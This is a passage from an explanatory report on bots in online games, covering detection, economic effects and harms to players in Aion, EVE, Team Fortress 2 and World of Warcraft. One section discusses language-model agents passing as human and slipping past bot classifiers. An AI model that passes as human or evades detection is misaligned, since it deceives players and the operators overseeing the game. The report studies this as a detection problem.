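| G3 | 130 | 84 | 1.81 | 1.41 |

GPT-4o removed between a third and almost half of the suspects, and the remaining groups looked more like the property of one owner. This is encouraging, but the researchers had no independent record of who was a bot, so the result does not establish how many of the removed characters were people. A smaller group also tends to contain fewer separate sets, whichever characters are removed, and the researchers did not compare GPT-4o's choices with removing the same number of characters at random.

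There is more evidence about a related NCSoft system, which has been in use since late 2024 and now covers seven games. Kim, Son and colleagues (2026) explain in *A CPU-Only Framework for Mining Collectively-Behaving Bots in MMORPGs* that the system records each character's position once a minute and looks for groups of four or more that move together. They chose four as the minimum after consulting bot experts and a legal adviser, because one person can hardly control that many characters at once for long.

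Staff then check each group's trades, payments and other evidence. Trades were especially useful because farm characters often hand over gold by paying another farm character an absurdly high price for an item. In one game, at least two members had paid the same account in about 80 percent of the groups with such purchases, compared with 1 or 2 percent for random groups of players.

At the strict setting it normally uses, NCSoft confirmed 91 percent of the flagged groups in one game and 85 percent in another, based on its internal criteria. A looser setting caught about three times as many characters, but the share of confirmed groups fell to 84 and 80 percent. NCSoft decided that catching the extra bots did not justify the additional reviewing and wrongful bans. The criteria are secret and include earlier penalties, so these figures partly measure how well the results match NCSoft's own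 past decisions.

Forbidden bots are harder to recognise when the operator allows some automation. One of the two games has a built-in mode that hunts monsters automatically, so two characters that spend hours in the same spot may belong to people using that mode. Reviewers need other evidence before they can call them bots.

### Appeals

A wrongly banned player needs a way to object, and the operator needs evidence it can show in response. Son and Kim note that penalties in online games often lead to legal disputes, especially when the evidence is weak. This is one reason NCSoft prefers methods that produce a picture, such as a map of characters moving in step, over complicated models that nobody can explain to a customer. But more detailed explanations also give bot makers more help in adapting.

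Jagex has struggled with that balance. In a survey of 7,000 players in December 2024, 77 percent of those who had appealed a ban were unhappy with the experience, according to Jagex's *Player Support is Changing* (2025). The company promised clearer reasons, though not full ones, and a second appeal for players who lost the first. It also said a second staff member checked every ban.

Jagex's *Player Support* (2025) reports that by the end of the year the company had issued about 4.4 million bans across its two versions of RuneScape, or more than 12,000 a day. At that rate, the second check must usually have been very quick or covered many accounts at once. Jagex had processed 89,000 appeals since September and put its false-positive rate at "less than 1%".

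Jagex did not say what this was a percentage of. One percent of the appeals would be 890 people, while one percent of the year's bans would be about 44,000. The figure may not include players who never appealed. The number of bans does not show how well Jagex tells bots from people either. Notebookcheck (2026) reports that Jagex banned over 6.2 million bot accounts in 2026 after improving its detection, but a higher total can also mean that farmers opened more accounts.

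When Jagex did lift a ban, the most common reason was that someone else had taken over the account and broken the rules with it. In those cases the detector may have been right that a bot was playing, even though the ban wrongly punished the account's owner.

### When the bot can talk and plan

None of these MMO studies tested a language-model agent. Such an agent can answer a game master, make friends and change its plans, so some of the older signals will weaken more than others.

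Operators can no longer rely on conversation to identify bots. Chen and colleagues wrote that a bot "cannot speak like a human", but this is no longer true. People can still detect bots fairly well if they know one another. *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026) describes middle-school pupils who tried to spot AI players in a live game of social deduction. Their F1 score, which falls when they miss an AI player or mistake a person for one, was 86.7 percent. They achieved this partly by drawing on shared context, which a game master questioning a stranger would not have.

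Language models were much worse at the same task. The best of them, a small OpenAI model called GPT-4o-mini, scored 68.4 percent, while labelling every player human would have scored 65.1 percent. Newer models may be better at detecting bots, but also at passing as human.

Research on websites suggests that detectors built for ordinary bots will miss many agents. Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, recorded 1,025 sessions in which Anthropic's model Claude used a web browser. They then tested four programs trained to classify visitors as human or bot. One caught every agent, but the other three each misclassified 30 to 39 percent of them as human. When the researchers retrained three kinds of program with a separate category for agents, all three identified every agent in the tests.

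This perfect score, achieved on websites, may not carry over to MMOs. The programs recognised the way browser-automation software sends clicks and mouse movements, and did not need the pauses a language model makes while it works out what to do, which the researchers had expected to be important. Agents that operate a computer differently might not leave the same traces. The human sessions also came from people solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep bots out, while the agents did other tasks. However, the agents remained detectable when the researchers removed the measurements most closely tied to the task.

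Agents may still have recognizable habits. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) reports that a classifier could tell which of 14 models was controlling a browser from the model's actions on the page, with an F1 score of up to 96 percent. If the same is true in games, hundreds of copies of one model run by a farm may behave alike even though nobody wrote them a script, which would help an operator group them. The similarity would not prove who owned them, because honest players might use the same model as an assistant.

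Repetition should still help operators identify bots wherever the game rewards it. An AI agent that finds the most profitable hunting route would earn the most by following it all day, just as a script does, and it may well write a script to do so. It could vary its plans to avoid detection, but its owner would earn less unless the other plans were as profitable.

The movement of money seems the most durable signal, because a farm has to collect its gold and deliver it to customers however well its agents talk and plan. Lee and colleagues found that farms on one Aion server had 83 characters on average, and it is hard to move the earnings of that many characters without leaving a pattern. This signal would weaken in EVE Frontier if farms there could cash out legally like everyone else.

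The hardest case is a single agent that plays a few hours a day for its owner's benefit, because it doesn't move in step with other bots or supply customers. Its owner may also play on the same account, as the part-time bot users in Lineage and Aion did, so the operator would have to decide how much help a player may have before the account counts as a bot. An honest owner could declare the agent, perhaps with a digital credential, but a rule-breaker would have no reason to. An operator can therefore enforce a rule against farming much more reliably than a rule against agents.

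## What bots do to a game's economy

An operator that can find farms still has to judge how much damage they do. Players often complain that bots cause inflation, and some bots do. Others make goods cheaper, which hurts different players.

### Currency bots and gathering bots

A bot that kills monsters for gold, or hunts pirates for a bounty, adds new gold to the game for many more hours than the designers expected. Players then have more gold to spend on the same goods, so prices rise. A bot that mines ore or picks herbs increases the supply of those goods without creating gold, so their prices fall.

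Suppose the players of a small invented world hold 10,000 gold and spend all of it every week, half on ore and half on potions. Miners sell 1,000 ore a week and brewers sell 500 potions. Sinks remove whatever gold ordinary players create. The price of either good is:

*price = gold spent on it per week ÷ units sold per week*

Ore therefore costs 5 gold and a potion costs 10. If a farm arrives, its currency bots could take 10,000 new gold from monsters, and the farm would sell that gold to players who spend it. Alternatively, its mining bots could bring another 1,000 ore to market every week. The farm would sell the gold it earned from the ore to other players, so the amount of gold in circulation would stay the same.

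The table tracks a miner who digs 20 ore a week, a hunter who loots 100 gold a week, and a saver with 1,000 gold in the bank. The game's own shops sell a horse for a fixed 500 gold.

| Once prices have settled | No bots | Currency bots | Mining bots | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold in circulation | 10,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Ore sold per week | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Price of ore | 5 | 10 | 2.5 | 5 |
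| Price of a potion | 10 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Potions the miner can buy per week | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Potions the hunter can buy per week | 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Potions the saver can buy in all | 100 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Weeks the miner needs to earn a horse | 5 | 2.5 | 10 | 5 |

Currency bots hurt players whose gold doesn't grow with prices. If the bots double prices, a saver's gold buys half as much, and so does the gold a hunter gets for loot. A miner keeps up with the price of potions because ore rises just as fast, and can buy a horse in half the time if its price is fixed. Mining bots halve the miner's income but don't harm the hunter or the saver, and a blacksmith who buys ore would gain because it costs less.

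With both kinds of bot running, ore costs 5 gold again, but all three players can now buy only half as many potions. Someone who watched only the price of ore would think the bots had done nothing.

Both effects are weaker in real game economies, because some of the extra gold disappears into repairs and other sinks, and some miners switch to other work when ore gets cheap. But the example does match what happened in EVE Online, where an implant became much more expensive after Unholy Rage removed the farmers who supplied it.

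The economist Edward Castronova described both effects in an expert report (excerpted in Virtually Blind, 2008) for Blizzard's lawsuit over Glider. In one example, a quest in World of Warcraft yields 6 gold and an Essence of Water, an ingredient for armour that should sell for another 6. Bots collect so much Essence that its price collapses. If the price fell to 2 gold, the quest would bring in 8 gold instead of 12, and a player would need to complete 50% more quests to afford a horse. Castronova added that bots flood the game with gold, so the player pays more for other people's goods.

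Both can happen at once, but they have opposite effects on how long it takes to earn the horse. In the invented world with both kinds of bot, the miner needs exactly as long as before. Castronova's claim that this time "skyrockets" is therefore true only if bots lower the price of what players sell by more than their gold raises it.

T-Machine (2008), a blog about online games, blamed the developers for hard-coding such prices as if nothing could go wrong. An operator could let the price of a horse follow the market, but if it doubled the price to match the inflation from currency bots, the hunter would need ten weeks to earn one instead of five.

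### Free money in Aion

Researchers need an operator's records to measure the trade in farmed gold. For *What Can Free Money Tell Us on the Virtual Black Market?*, Woo, Kwon and colleagues studied a month of trades from 2010 on one server of NCSoft's Aion. They looked for "free money", in-game money that one character gave another without getting goods in return. Such a payment could be a present to a friend or the delivery of gold that the recipient had paid for outside the game.

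The researchers drew a network in which each character was a point and each trade a line between two points. They removed every line except those for free-money payments. Few characters and very few trades remained, but these accounted for most of the money.

| | All trades in the network | Free money | Free money's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 29,612 | 2,884 | 9.7% |
| Trades | 252,859 | 4,719 | 1.9% |
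| Money moved, converted to dollars | $100,593 | $62,526 | 62.2% |

The average free-money payment was worth about $13, while the average for all other trades was 15 cents. The shape of the network suggested a business rather than friends giving each other large presents, because one would expect friends to return favours. Of the 2,205 characters in its two largest clusters, 86.3 percent only received free money and 10.8 percent only gave it. The remaining 2.9 percent mostly collected from a few characters and paid out to many.

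Woo and colleagues concluded that these were buyers, farmers and brokers, and that 93.4 percent of the free money, which would be 58 percent of all the money in the network, was probably connected with real-money trading. They had not yet checked the result against NCSoft's list of banned accounts.

The 62.2 percent figure probably overstates the black market's share of Aion's economy, because a coin that passes from farmer to broker to buyer is counted twice. The total also seems to leave out a lot of ordinary commerce. In *Crime Scene Reconstruction*, Kwon, Mohaisen and colleagues (2016) give the same figures and say they excluded trades made through players' shops and in-game intermediaries. They started with about 3.2 million transactions for the month, so the network may cover only about 8 percent of them.

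Even so, the measurement shows that gold sellers handled a large part of the money that characters gave each other directly. It does not measure how much gold the farmers created or what happened to prices, and it includes farmers who played by hand.

### How a farm divides the work

Kwon and colleagues went on to study the farms themselves, using three months of Aion records. They found three jobs:

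- **Farmers** kill monsters and harvest materials. They pass their gold to a banker and their goods to a merchant.
- **Merchants** sell the goods to other players for gold, which they also pass to a banker.
- **Bankers** hold the gold and sell it to customers for real money. They hardly play the game.

A single farm can therefore push prices both up and down. Its farmers loot new gold, while its merchants add to the supply of goods and collect gold that other players already had.

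The researchers identified 3,725 farmers, 17 merchants and 76 bankers, or about 49 farmers for every banker. They grouped characters that traded with one another and shared internet connections, and found 49 farms of 6 to 590 characters each.

Their estimates of the farms' income, more than $12,000 a month for the smallest and $107,000 for the largest, are harder to believe. Even at $12,000 each, the 49 farms would together earn $588,000 a month, nearly six times the money that Woo and colleagues saw change hands on a server in a month. The income estimates may include the value of goods, but the paper does not reconcile the two figures.

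The division of work protects the farm's savings, because each farmer is easy to replace and holds little gold, having passed its earnings on. NCSoft carried out ten ban operations during 12 weeks of the study, and the farms responded by recruiting new farmers or lying low for a while. The farms shrank, but their wealth fell only slightly.

NCSoft later concentrated on bankers, banning far fewer characters and confiscating much more gold. This also does more to reverse inflation, because seizing a banker's gold takes it out of the economy, as a sink does, while banning a farmer only stops it from producing more.

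*No Silk Road for Online Gamers!* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2018) found similar structures in about 6 million trades from NCSoft's Lineage. In the largest farms, hundreds of characters traded only with a few at the centre. NCSoft had banned 66 percent of the characters in these groups for using bots, compared with 10 percent in the largest community of ordinary players.

Other groups formed long chains and made money by buying goods cheaply and reselling them for more. They added neither gold nor goods to the economy, but they held more of the server's wealth than any other kind of group. Lineage penalised a character that used a shop more than forty times in a week, so the trader passed its whole stock to the next character in the chain and took it back a week later.

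The market also became more concentrated as servers aged, from many competing gold sellers to a few very large groups that supplied most of the buyers. With fewer competitors, sellers may find it easier to keep the price of gold up, although the researchers did not test this.

Researchers estimated that real-money trading in Lineage was worth about $60 million a year, a quarter of the game's sales in 2014. This estimate is rough, because their weekly counts of suspected sales only partly tracked those on two Korean trading websites (the correlation was 0.47, where 1 is perfect).

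### EVE Online's inflation scare

EVE Online seems like a good place to test whether bots cause inflation, because its players share a single server and depend on one another for ships and equipment. In early 2018, many players were sure that bots did. PC Gamer's *Bots are threatening EVE Online's economy and players are fed up* traces the alarm to the pilot Stu Miner, who visited the remote region of Omist. In each star system he entered, a huge ship called a Nyx immediately stopped killing computer-controlled pirates and fled.

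Miner set an obvious trap, a bubble that prevents ships from warping away, and logged off. When he came back, a Nyx, a very expensive ship, had flown straight into it. The Nyx slowly flew out without shooting at his much weaker ship. Members of his group later used the same trick to destroy eight Nyxes.

The game pays a bounty for each pirate killed, so these would have been currency bots. One player estimated that the whole ring could make 1.1 trillion ISK a month by running for ten hours a day. At the time, 500 PLEX cost $20 and sold for about 1.6 billion ISK, so the ring's monthly income would have been worth $13,750. The ISK would probably have sold for less on the black market.

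Players also complained of mining bots, bots that traded at market hubs, and smaller ships that hunted pirates automatically. Mining bots would have lowered the price of minerals, so the overall effect of bots on a shipbuilder, for example, is hard to guess.

The best evidence of inflation was the price of PLEX, which had risen 160 percent in a year according to the game's market history. If new ISK had been the only cause, other prices should have risen about as much, except for goods that had become more plentiful. PC Gamer had no comparison with other prices and warned that other things also affect the price of PLEX. Players might have found more uses for it or put less of it up for sale.

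Some players feared that botters would also use their wealth to win wars. The owners of an ISK gambling site had already paid for a campaign against the game's strongest faction, but nobody had shown that botters were doing the same.

CCP agreed that botting was "an absolute plague" and said it had removed just under a thousand accounts over one weekend. It did not confirm that the pilots in Omist were bots, and they were still playing when the article appeared. A member of their former alliance said he had known them for five years without suspecting anything.

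Ban counts don't measure how much bots affected prices. CCP Games' *Security Update* (2018) counted 3,388 bans for botting since the beginning of June. Eight years later, MMOHuts' *EVE Online posts February ban numbers* reported more than 4,000 permanent bans, mostly for real-money trading and automation. But some of the accounts CCP bans never earn any ISK. According to CCP Games' *Monthly Ban Report* (2026), "macro use" includes automated chat spam, and programs also create accounts in bulk, most of which the company closes before they can log in.

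CCP Games also publishes a monthly economic report with data that players can download. These data cannot separate bots from people, because CCP does not detect every bot. In reply to one report, a player complained that rich players were producing too much ice, a mined resource, by running many accounts they barely watched. Bots or a large number of ordinary miners could have produced the same surplus.

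The Nosy Gamer (2018) reported that the black-market price of ISK rose after CCP began a wave of bot bans on 23 May. The bans reportedly hit several Chinese corporations (player organisations in EVE), one of which lost over 200 billion ISK. A smaller supply of farmed ISK would raise its price, but wars against groups that rented out territory could also have stopped sellers from restocking. The blogger did not attribute the whole rise to the bans.

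The evidence from EVE therefore shows that bots earned ISK and that gold sellers depended on them, but any estimate of how much bots raised the prices other players paid is still a guess.

### Do buyers gain more than others lose?

Economists disagree about whether real-money trading, which pays for much of the farming, does more harm than good. Castronova (2006), in *A cost-benefit analysis of real-money trade in the products of synthetic economies*, treated it as a negative externality, a cost that falls on people who take no part in the deal. He estimated the harm at several million dollars a year for every 100,000 users and thought it might justify government intervention. A harm of $3 million would be $30 per user a year, or two months' subscription to World of Warcraft. But Castronova only simulated the size of the effects, and he said a solid estimate would need more data from the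 industry.

The opposing view is that gold farmers save time for players who have too little of it. Suppose a buyer pays $20 for gold that takes ten hours to earn, and would have paid up to $5 to avoid each hour. The buyer is $30 better off. If 25 of every 100 players each make one such purchase, they are $750 better off in total. That share of buyers is roughly the highest in the surveys that Lehdonvirta and Ernkvist collected.

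A harm of $30 per player would come to $3,000 for the same 100 people. Each buyer would have to make four such purchases a year for the gains to match the harm, or somewhat fewer if we also count what the sellers earn. The answer depends on how much buyers value their time and how much everyone else minds, and nobody has measured either well.

Some of the buyers' gain is also temporary. Players who buy gold to get ahead lose their advantage once others buy it too, though those who buy it to catch up with friends still get to play with them.

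Real-money trading might even bring in players. Lee and colleagues cite Junsok Huhh, who argued that it contributed to the commercial success of online games. Huhh based this argument on network effects, which make a game more attractive to each player as more people join.

In the Glider case, Castronova's expert report assumed that a player needed 480 hours to reach the top level, which would take eight months at two hours a day, or 20 days for a bot running day and night. On these figures, Blizzard would lose seven months' subscription, or $105, for every Glider user. The company claimed about $10.5 million in lost subscriptions, which equals $105 times the 100,000 copies that Glider's maker had sold.

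That calculation assumes that everyone who bought Glider would otherwise have spent eight months levelling by hand, and that people stop paying when they reach the top level. Both assumptions are doubtful. Someone who hates levelling may quit long before then, and raids give players a reason to stay afterwards. A self-described addict who commented on Virtually Blind's article said the best part of the game began only at the highest levels.

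Glider's maker hired its own economist, Koleman Strumpf. *Responses to Summary Judgment Motions Filed* (Duranske, 2008) reports that Strumpf found no convincing evidence that the program harmed World of Warcraft or Blizzard, and argued that it might increase playing time and subscriptions. Each economist was working for a party to the lawsuit. Blizzard's estimate that it spent $970,000 a year on catching bots and answering complaints about them is easier to accept than its estimate of lost subscriptions, but it doesn't measure damage to the game's economy.

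Sony Online Entertainment, an American operator, allowed real-money trading on some of its servers, which made a rare comparison possible. Koster reviewed the company's report in *SOE whitepaper on Station Exchange* and found few differences between these servers and the others. On the trading servers, guilds (players' clubs) were a little larger, characters gained levels slightly more slowly, and players had more cash, pets and furnishings.

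This is evidence that buying and selling for real money doesn't always wreck a game. It is weaker evidence about bots, since people can sell things they earned by playing normally. Players who disliked the trade may also have avoided those servers.

### Testing the rules on simulated players

An operator can't easily settle such questions by experiment, because it has no copy of its world with the same players where it could test a different rule. *Empowering Economic Simulation for Massively Multiplayer Online Games through Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents a substitute called MMOAgent, which fills a simple model of an MMO economy with language-model agents that imitate different kinds of player.

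The researchers, several of whom worked for the Chinese games company NetEase, started with records of real players in one of its MMOs. They grouped players with similar habits and had GPT-4 write a description of each group, such as "casual gamer" or "spending enthusiast". They based more of the simulated players on the larger groups.

At each step of the simulation, an agent goes through the following cycle:

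1. It receives a written summary of its possessions, nearby resources, auction prices and messages from other agents.
2. It consults a record of its last ten steps and a longer memory of actions that paid off.
3. It chooses what to do, such as gathering materials, improving its character, trading or spending real money.
4. The simulation checks whether the rules allow the action. If they don't, it gives the reason and the agent can choose again.

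The agent also reviews its results from time to time and writes itself a new strategy. Agents can bargain with one another by chat, which they couldn't do in the earlier simulation the researchers built on.

The main test ran 30 agents for 200 steps. Auction prices rose when bids outnumbered offers, with a correlation of 0.67. Materials sold for 6.86 tokens on average at auction and 6.46 in private deals. Agents that were reluctant to spend money gathered and traded, while big spenders bought what they needed.

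The researchers then varied the supply of resources. They measured equality with the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, adjusted for the number of players *N*:

*equality = 1 − Gini × N ÷ (N − 1)*

The result is 1 if all the characters become equally powerful and 0 if one has all the power. The agents spent more real money and ended up less equal when resources were scarce than when they were plentiful. An operator could use such runs to compare several settings for a faucet before trying one on its customers.

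There is not yet enough evidence to trust the simulation that much. The researchers compared its prices with the general rule of supply and demand, not with prices in NetEase's game. Thirty agents are few for an MMO, and they ran on GPT-3.5, which was already old when the paper appeared. The agents sometimes tried to spend tokens they did not have, and tended to fall back on routine tasks because they had little information about the game.

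The simulation did not include any bots either. A useful next step would be to run it once with scripts that collect currency, once with scripts that gather goods, and once with both. This would show whether the simulated miners changed jobs when ore became cheap, and how much changing jobs protected them. But real farmers make money by finding loopholes the designers overlooked, and agents that fall back on routine tasks are unlikely to find them first.

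## What bots do to the people who play beside them

Farmers mostly harm other players as a side effect of making money. The worst bots in Team Fortress 2, Valve's 2007 team shooter, joined matches and ruined them without farming anything. Their owners seem to have run them mainly for fun, so cheaper gold or limits on trade would not have stopped them.

### The Team Fortress 2 bot crisis

In an ordinary Team Fortress 2 match, two teams of up to 12 players fight each other, and each player picks a class, such as medic or sniper. A sniper who aims well can kill most opponents with one shot to the head. People had long cheated with aimbots, programs that aim for them. In April 2020 Valve confirmed that the game's source code had leaked, and players soon began meeting snipers that no human was controlling. PC Gamer's *How the Team Fortress 2 community brought it back from the brink* describes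 these bots entering official matches with their guns pointing at the sky and killing everyone.

The leak may have made such bots easier to write, but it cannot be the whole explanation. Save.TF's *#SaveTF2*, the website of a 2024 players' campaign, dates the trouble to about 2019, before the leak.

The abuse got worse over time. Bots played static over the voice channel, filled the chat with hate speech and posted links to child sexual abuse material. The players' main defence is voting to kick someone out of a match, which works only if most of the voters are people who want a decent game. The bots copied the names of real players, which made it harder to vote the bots out, and voted together to remove humans.

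Many players retreated to servers that other players ran. The game's monthly average never fell below 65,000 players, but nobody knows how many of those were bots.

The YouTuber Toofty interviewed several cheaters about their motives. Some had a grudge against certain developers or claimed to cheat only against certain strategies, but most thought it was funny to upset people. Toofty described them as "bored and sometimes lonely kids messing about". He published the interviews in February 2020, before the leak, so they may not represent everyone who ran bots in the worst years. The Save.TF campaign reported that by 2024 bot owners were also advertising "bot immunity" to desperate players, an offer it considered a scam. Any sales would have depended on the misery the bots were already causing.

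People who farm with bots for money give up when their accounts cost more than they earn, but people who use bots to ruin matches for fun have no income to lose, and their victims' anger is part of the reward. Team Fortress 2 is also free to play, so a banned bot owner can easily start again.

### Two campaigns

In May 2022 a YouTuber called SquimJim asked viewers to email Valve and gave them a letter to copy. Other video makers turned this into a larger campaign, #SaveTF2, and asked their audiences to be respectful. The campaign drew more than 400,000 tweets. Valve then used Team Fortress 2's official Twitter account for the first time since 2020, telling players "we hear you" and promising to improve things.

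That June and July, Valve closed a loophole that let people cheat on secure servers. It also let both teams hold a kick vote at the same time, which helped players remove bots they had spotted. On 19 August it took the servers offline for a few minutes, and players saw what looked like thousands of bans. The number of people playing at once rose from 68,000 in May to 130,000 in September. PC Gamer declared the crisis over, but Windows Central's *Desperate Team Fortress 2 fans get Save TF2 trending again* (2024) reported at the start of 2024 that things had not improved much.

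Some bot owners also attacked their critics. 404 Media's *'Team Fortress 2' Botters Use AI Voice to Defame Critic* reports that they used AI to clone the voice of Megascatterbomb, a YouTuber who had drawn attention to the bots. The bots then said hateful things in his voice during matches. Save.TF also accuses bot owners of publishing people's private details and of swatting a critic (making a false emergency call to send armed police to the victim's home).

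The second campaign, #FixTF2, began on 3 June 2024. It asked Valve for anti-cheat software that worked and an open line of communication. When Windows Central's *Enough is enough* reported on the campaign, more than 200,000 people had signed its petition, and angry reviews had lowered the game's recent rating on Steam, Valve's online store, to "Mostly Negative".

On 27 June many bots vanished at once. PC Gamer's *Team Fortress 2's player count doubles after fan pressure* gives an estimate of 16,000, roughly a quarter of all the players online. If they had been spread evenly, every full match would have had five or six bots, though in practice the official servers would have had more than their share. After the purge, an experienced bot-spotter took 20 minutes to find a bot, which was spinning on the spot.

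Valve refused to discuss the bans. On its new help page, it answered "No" to players who wanted to know the reason for a ban, wanted to appeal, or had not been using their account at the time, so an innocent player has no remedy.

The number of players rose from about 60,000 on 27 June to about 145,000 within days. It had also nearly doubled after the 2022 fixes. Some people may have returned out of curiosity, but the increases suggest that bots had been keeping many players away.

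In September the organisers delivered more than 340,000 signatures to Valve's headquarters in a book of over 600 pages. Save.TF reported at the time that the game had been nearly free of cheating bots for over two months, the longest period in about five years. This is the campaigners' own judgement, but they had little reason to flatter Valve, whose earlier apathy they had called "appalling".

### The casino bots

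In June 2026, on World of Warcraft servers that recreate the game's first expansion, dozens of characters with names like Gäsínö and Câsinö stood in the capital cities and invited passing players to gamble, according to PC Games' *WoW* (2026). They also sent private messages and flooded the public chat with advertisements.

Several players would put in gold, usually for a dice game, hoping to win thousands. Mein-MMO's *WoW Classic* explains that the organisers collected the gold, disappeared and sold it for real money. The scam supplied the same black market as farming, but with gold that other players had already earned.

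PC Games wrote that people, not scripts, controlled these characters. If so, most of them were not bots in the strict sense, although everyone called them that. The work suits a person because the scammer has to persuade the victim to hand over gold. A language-model agent could probably do some of that persuading too.

World of Warcraft does not normally let players attack characters on their own side, so players had to find other ways to kill the casino bots. Warlocks summoned demons called infernals, which hurt everyone nearby. PC Gamer's *WoW Classic players are in an arms race against annoying RMT casinos* describes a player who travelled to a distant region, caught a curse that releases a monster when it runs out, teleported back to the city and ran at a casino bot. Others lured a powerful monster all the way from a forest.

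The scammers responded by paying to boost their characters straight to level 58, which made them harder to kill but at least raised the cost of each account. Mein-MMO's *In WoW Classic there is a massacre* reports that they also used dozens of accounts to report an attacker at the same time, which could trigger an automatic temporary ban. As with the kick vote in Team Fortress 2, anyone who controlled enough accounts could use the reporting system against other players.

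Tom Ellis, a senior producer on World of Warcraft, told players to keep reporting the casinos, "or dropping infernals on them". Blizzard planned to remove the casino characters much faster so that the scam would earn less. This should work better against casinos than against ordinary farms, because a casino has to advertise, which makes it easy for staff to find. But a victim can lose thousands of gold in a single game, so even a short-lived casino might be profitable. Ellis did not promise that the plan would succeed, and GameStar's *WoW wird aktuell von Casino-Bots heimgesucht* (2026) reported on 16 June that Blizzard was still working on a solution.

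### Players who hunt bots

Some World of Warcraft players kill bots as a hobby. The anthropologist Petridis (2026) describes perhaps the best known of them, a YouTuber called Madskillzzhc, in *Αυτοματοποίηση, bots και τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στο παιχνίδι World of Warcraft*, a study of how the game's players regard automation. Madskillzzhc teaches viewers to recognise and kill bots. Players often pay him in gold to kill bots, and he sometimes pays others who film their own kills. His website displays wanted posters, ranks the hunters and totals the time and money the bots' owners have lost.

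Killing fellow players in this way could count as griefing. Madskillzzhc replies that a bot is really an NPC, and the game is built around killing NPCs. That is a fair answer if the target is a bot. But hunters can judge a character only by its behavior, without the trade and login records an operator can check, so they may kill a human player by mistake.

CCP avoided this problem in EVE Online by choosing the targets itself. During a week of game-master events, the company moved botters' ships to a normally safe part of space and marked them as suspects, so anyone could shoot them. Players and computer-controlled ships attacked them, according to Mein-MMO's *In EVE Online, bots were massacred for the amusement of the masses*. Most fans were delighted. A day later, a CCP employee admitted that the company had forgotten to ban the bots in its excitement and had now done so.

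A ban would have done almost everything the massacre did. The massacre was useful because it showed honest players, who had felt like fools when they saw others cheat and profit, that the operator was on their side. RuneScape's trials with rotten tomatoes were useful for the same reason.

When players act against bots themselves, they are also harmed. Another Mein-MMO article, *WoW Classic*, describes how a group sabotaged a bot that was collecting honour, a reward for fighting other players. One of them stayed in the bot's group and killed NPCs whose deaths penalised everyone in it. Within hours they had undone a week of the bot's work, but the player who killed the NPCs had also ruined his own standing. The bot was still active after the next ban wave.

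Protest can be less risky for bystanders, because it puts pressure on the game's operator without requiring anyone to decide which character is a bot. In 2020, Rock Paper Shotgun's *World Of Warcraft Classic just booted over 74,000 bot accounts* reported that more than 50 players had marched through the city of Orgrimmar to protest against bots that were crowding them out of the best hunting grounds.

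### Mistaken for a Chinese farmer

In World of Warcraft's early years, players who looked for gold farmers were mostly looking for people rather than bots. Petridis describes a test that the media scholar Lisa Nakamura studied. A player sent a private message to a suspicious character and, if it didn't answer or answered in poor English, concluded that it belonged to a Chinese gold farmer.

The test could not establish anyone's nationality, and it was a poor way to find farmers. If one character in ten were a farmer, and every farmer failed along with a third of everyone else, three-quarters of those who failed would be innocent.

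Players had some reason to associate farming with China, where Heeks guessed that more than four-fifths of the work was done. But that share was little evidence that any one player with poor English was a farmer, and it does not explain the contempt for farmers. Nick Yee, a researcher who studied online players, compared them to Chinese immigrants in the nineteenth-century United States, who did unwanted jobs such as laundry and met with hostility for it. Farmers likewise did the dull work that richer players wanted to skip, and Julian Dibbell described their shifts as long and badly paid.

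Nakamura found the same imbalance in a fan-made music video, *Ni Hao*. The video mocked the farmers, showing them as identical figures carrying pickaxes, but did not mock the Western players who bought their gold. Bonnie Nardi and Yong Ming Kow, who also studied the video, objected that Western accounts made Chinese farming look like crude manual labour and ignored the technical skill that went into automating it. The stereotype also left out Western bot makers, such as the companies behind Glider and Honorbuddy.

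Calling someone a bot makes it easier to forget that a person may be there. Many players called the human farmers "bots" because the farmers repeated the same task and did not talk. But as Petridis points out, the game made everyone who needed materials repeat the same tasks. In 2026, players also called the people behind the casinos bots.

Players in China suffer from farming too. Mein-MMO's *WoW in China* describes groups of 5 to 20 bots killing everything within reach, and sellers who bombard players with private messages when they enter a capital city. In some raids, the organisers threw out 29 players just before the final boss and replaced them with customers who had paid for the kill.

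Petridis argues that players' hostility has shifted since the 2010s from Chinese gold farmers to bots. Guides to spotting bots now list signs such as walking in perfectly straight lines, running into the same obstacle repeatedly, and always healing at exactly the same level of health. Players who once took silence as a sign of a Chinese worker now take it as a sign of a program. Madskillzzhc has repeated a claim that a "Botting Mafia" operates from Taiwan, but he makes little of the location and constantly stresses that bots are not human.

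The evidence for this shift comes from forum threads, videos and remarks by other players, so we cannot tell from it how many people changed their minds. Petridis also treats the shift as a change of emphasis, and says that some players still blame China. In late 2026, GRYOnline.pl ran a report on World of Warcraft: Forever under a headline saying that players believed the game's bots came from Asia.

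Language models make the old test even less fair. A person who speaks little English may now be more likely to fail it than a chatting bot like the private-server bots Piwoński described.

### Copying cheats and choosing company

Bots may also lead other players to cheat, as players of Ultima Online and Tibia complained. Some cheaters Toofty interviewed also said they were only responding to certain tactics. These accounts are plausible, but people who break a rule have a reason to blame someone else.

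Cheaters may also have friends who cheat because people often choose friends like themselves, even if neither influenced the other. Petridis describes a "botting scene" whose members gather on the chat service Discord, make and sell sophisticated bots, and look down on "normal" players. Someone who joins to buy a bot has already decided to use one. But tutorials and advice could lead a player with a simple script to acquire several advanced bots, so the same person can both seek out other bot users and be influenced by them.

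Chance encounters can help to separate the influence of cheaters from players' choice of company. If a game matches strangers at random, players do not choose whether they meet a cheater. If those who meet one are later more likely to start cheating than similar players who do not, their choice of company cannot explain the difference. The difference could still have more than one cause, since some players might copy a trick that works while others want revenge.

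Players who meet bots can also leave. Many people returned to Team Fortress 2 after each purge of bots, which suggests that leaving was common there.

### Bots that people want

Many players in Petridis's study say that bots now outnumber people in many games, and that they are beginning to feel alone in a simulation. This reason for disliking bots has little to do with gold or fairness. One player joked that people could stop arguing about who was best and download a program that played every class the same way.

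Others say that farming never bothered them and that people exaggerate the harm. Some enjoy making bots because it teaches them to program and shows them how the game works. Bot owners also complain about games that artificially slow progress and set daily tasks, so that anyone who misses a day falls behind. "Live your life and let the bot live its own," said one of Petridis's fellow players. These owners use a bot to keep up with the chores while they do something else.

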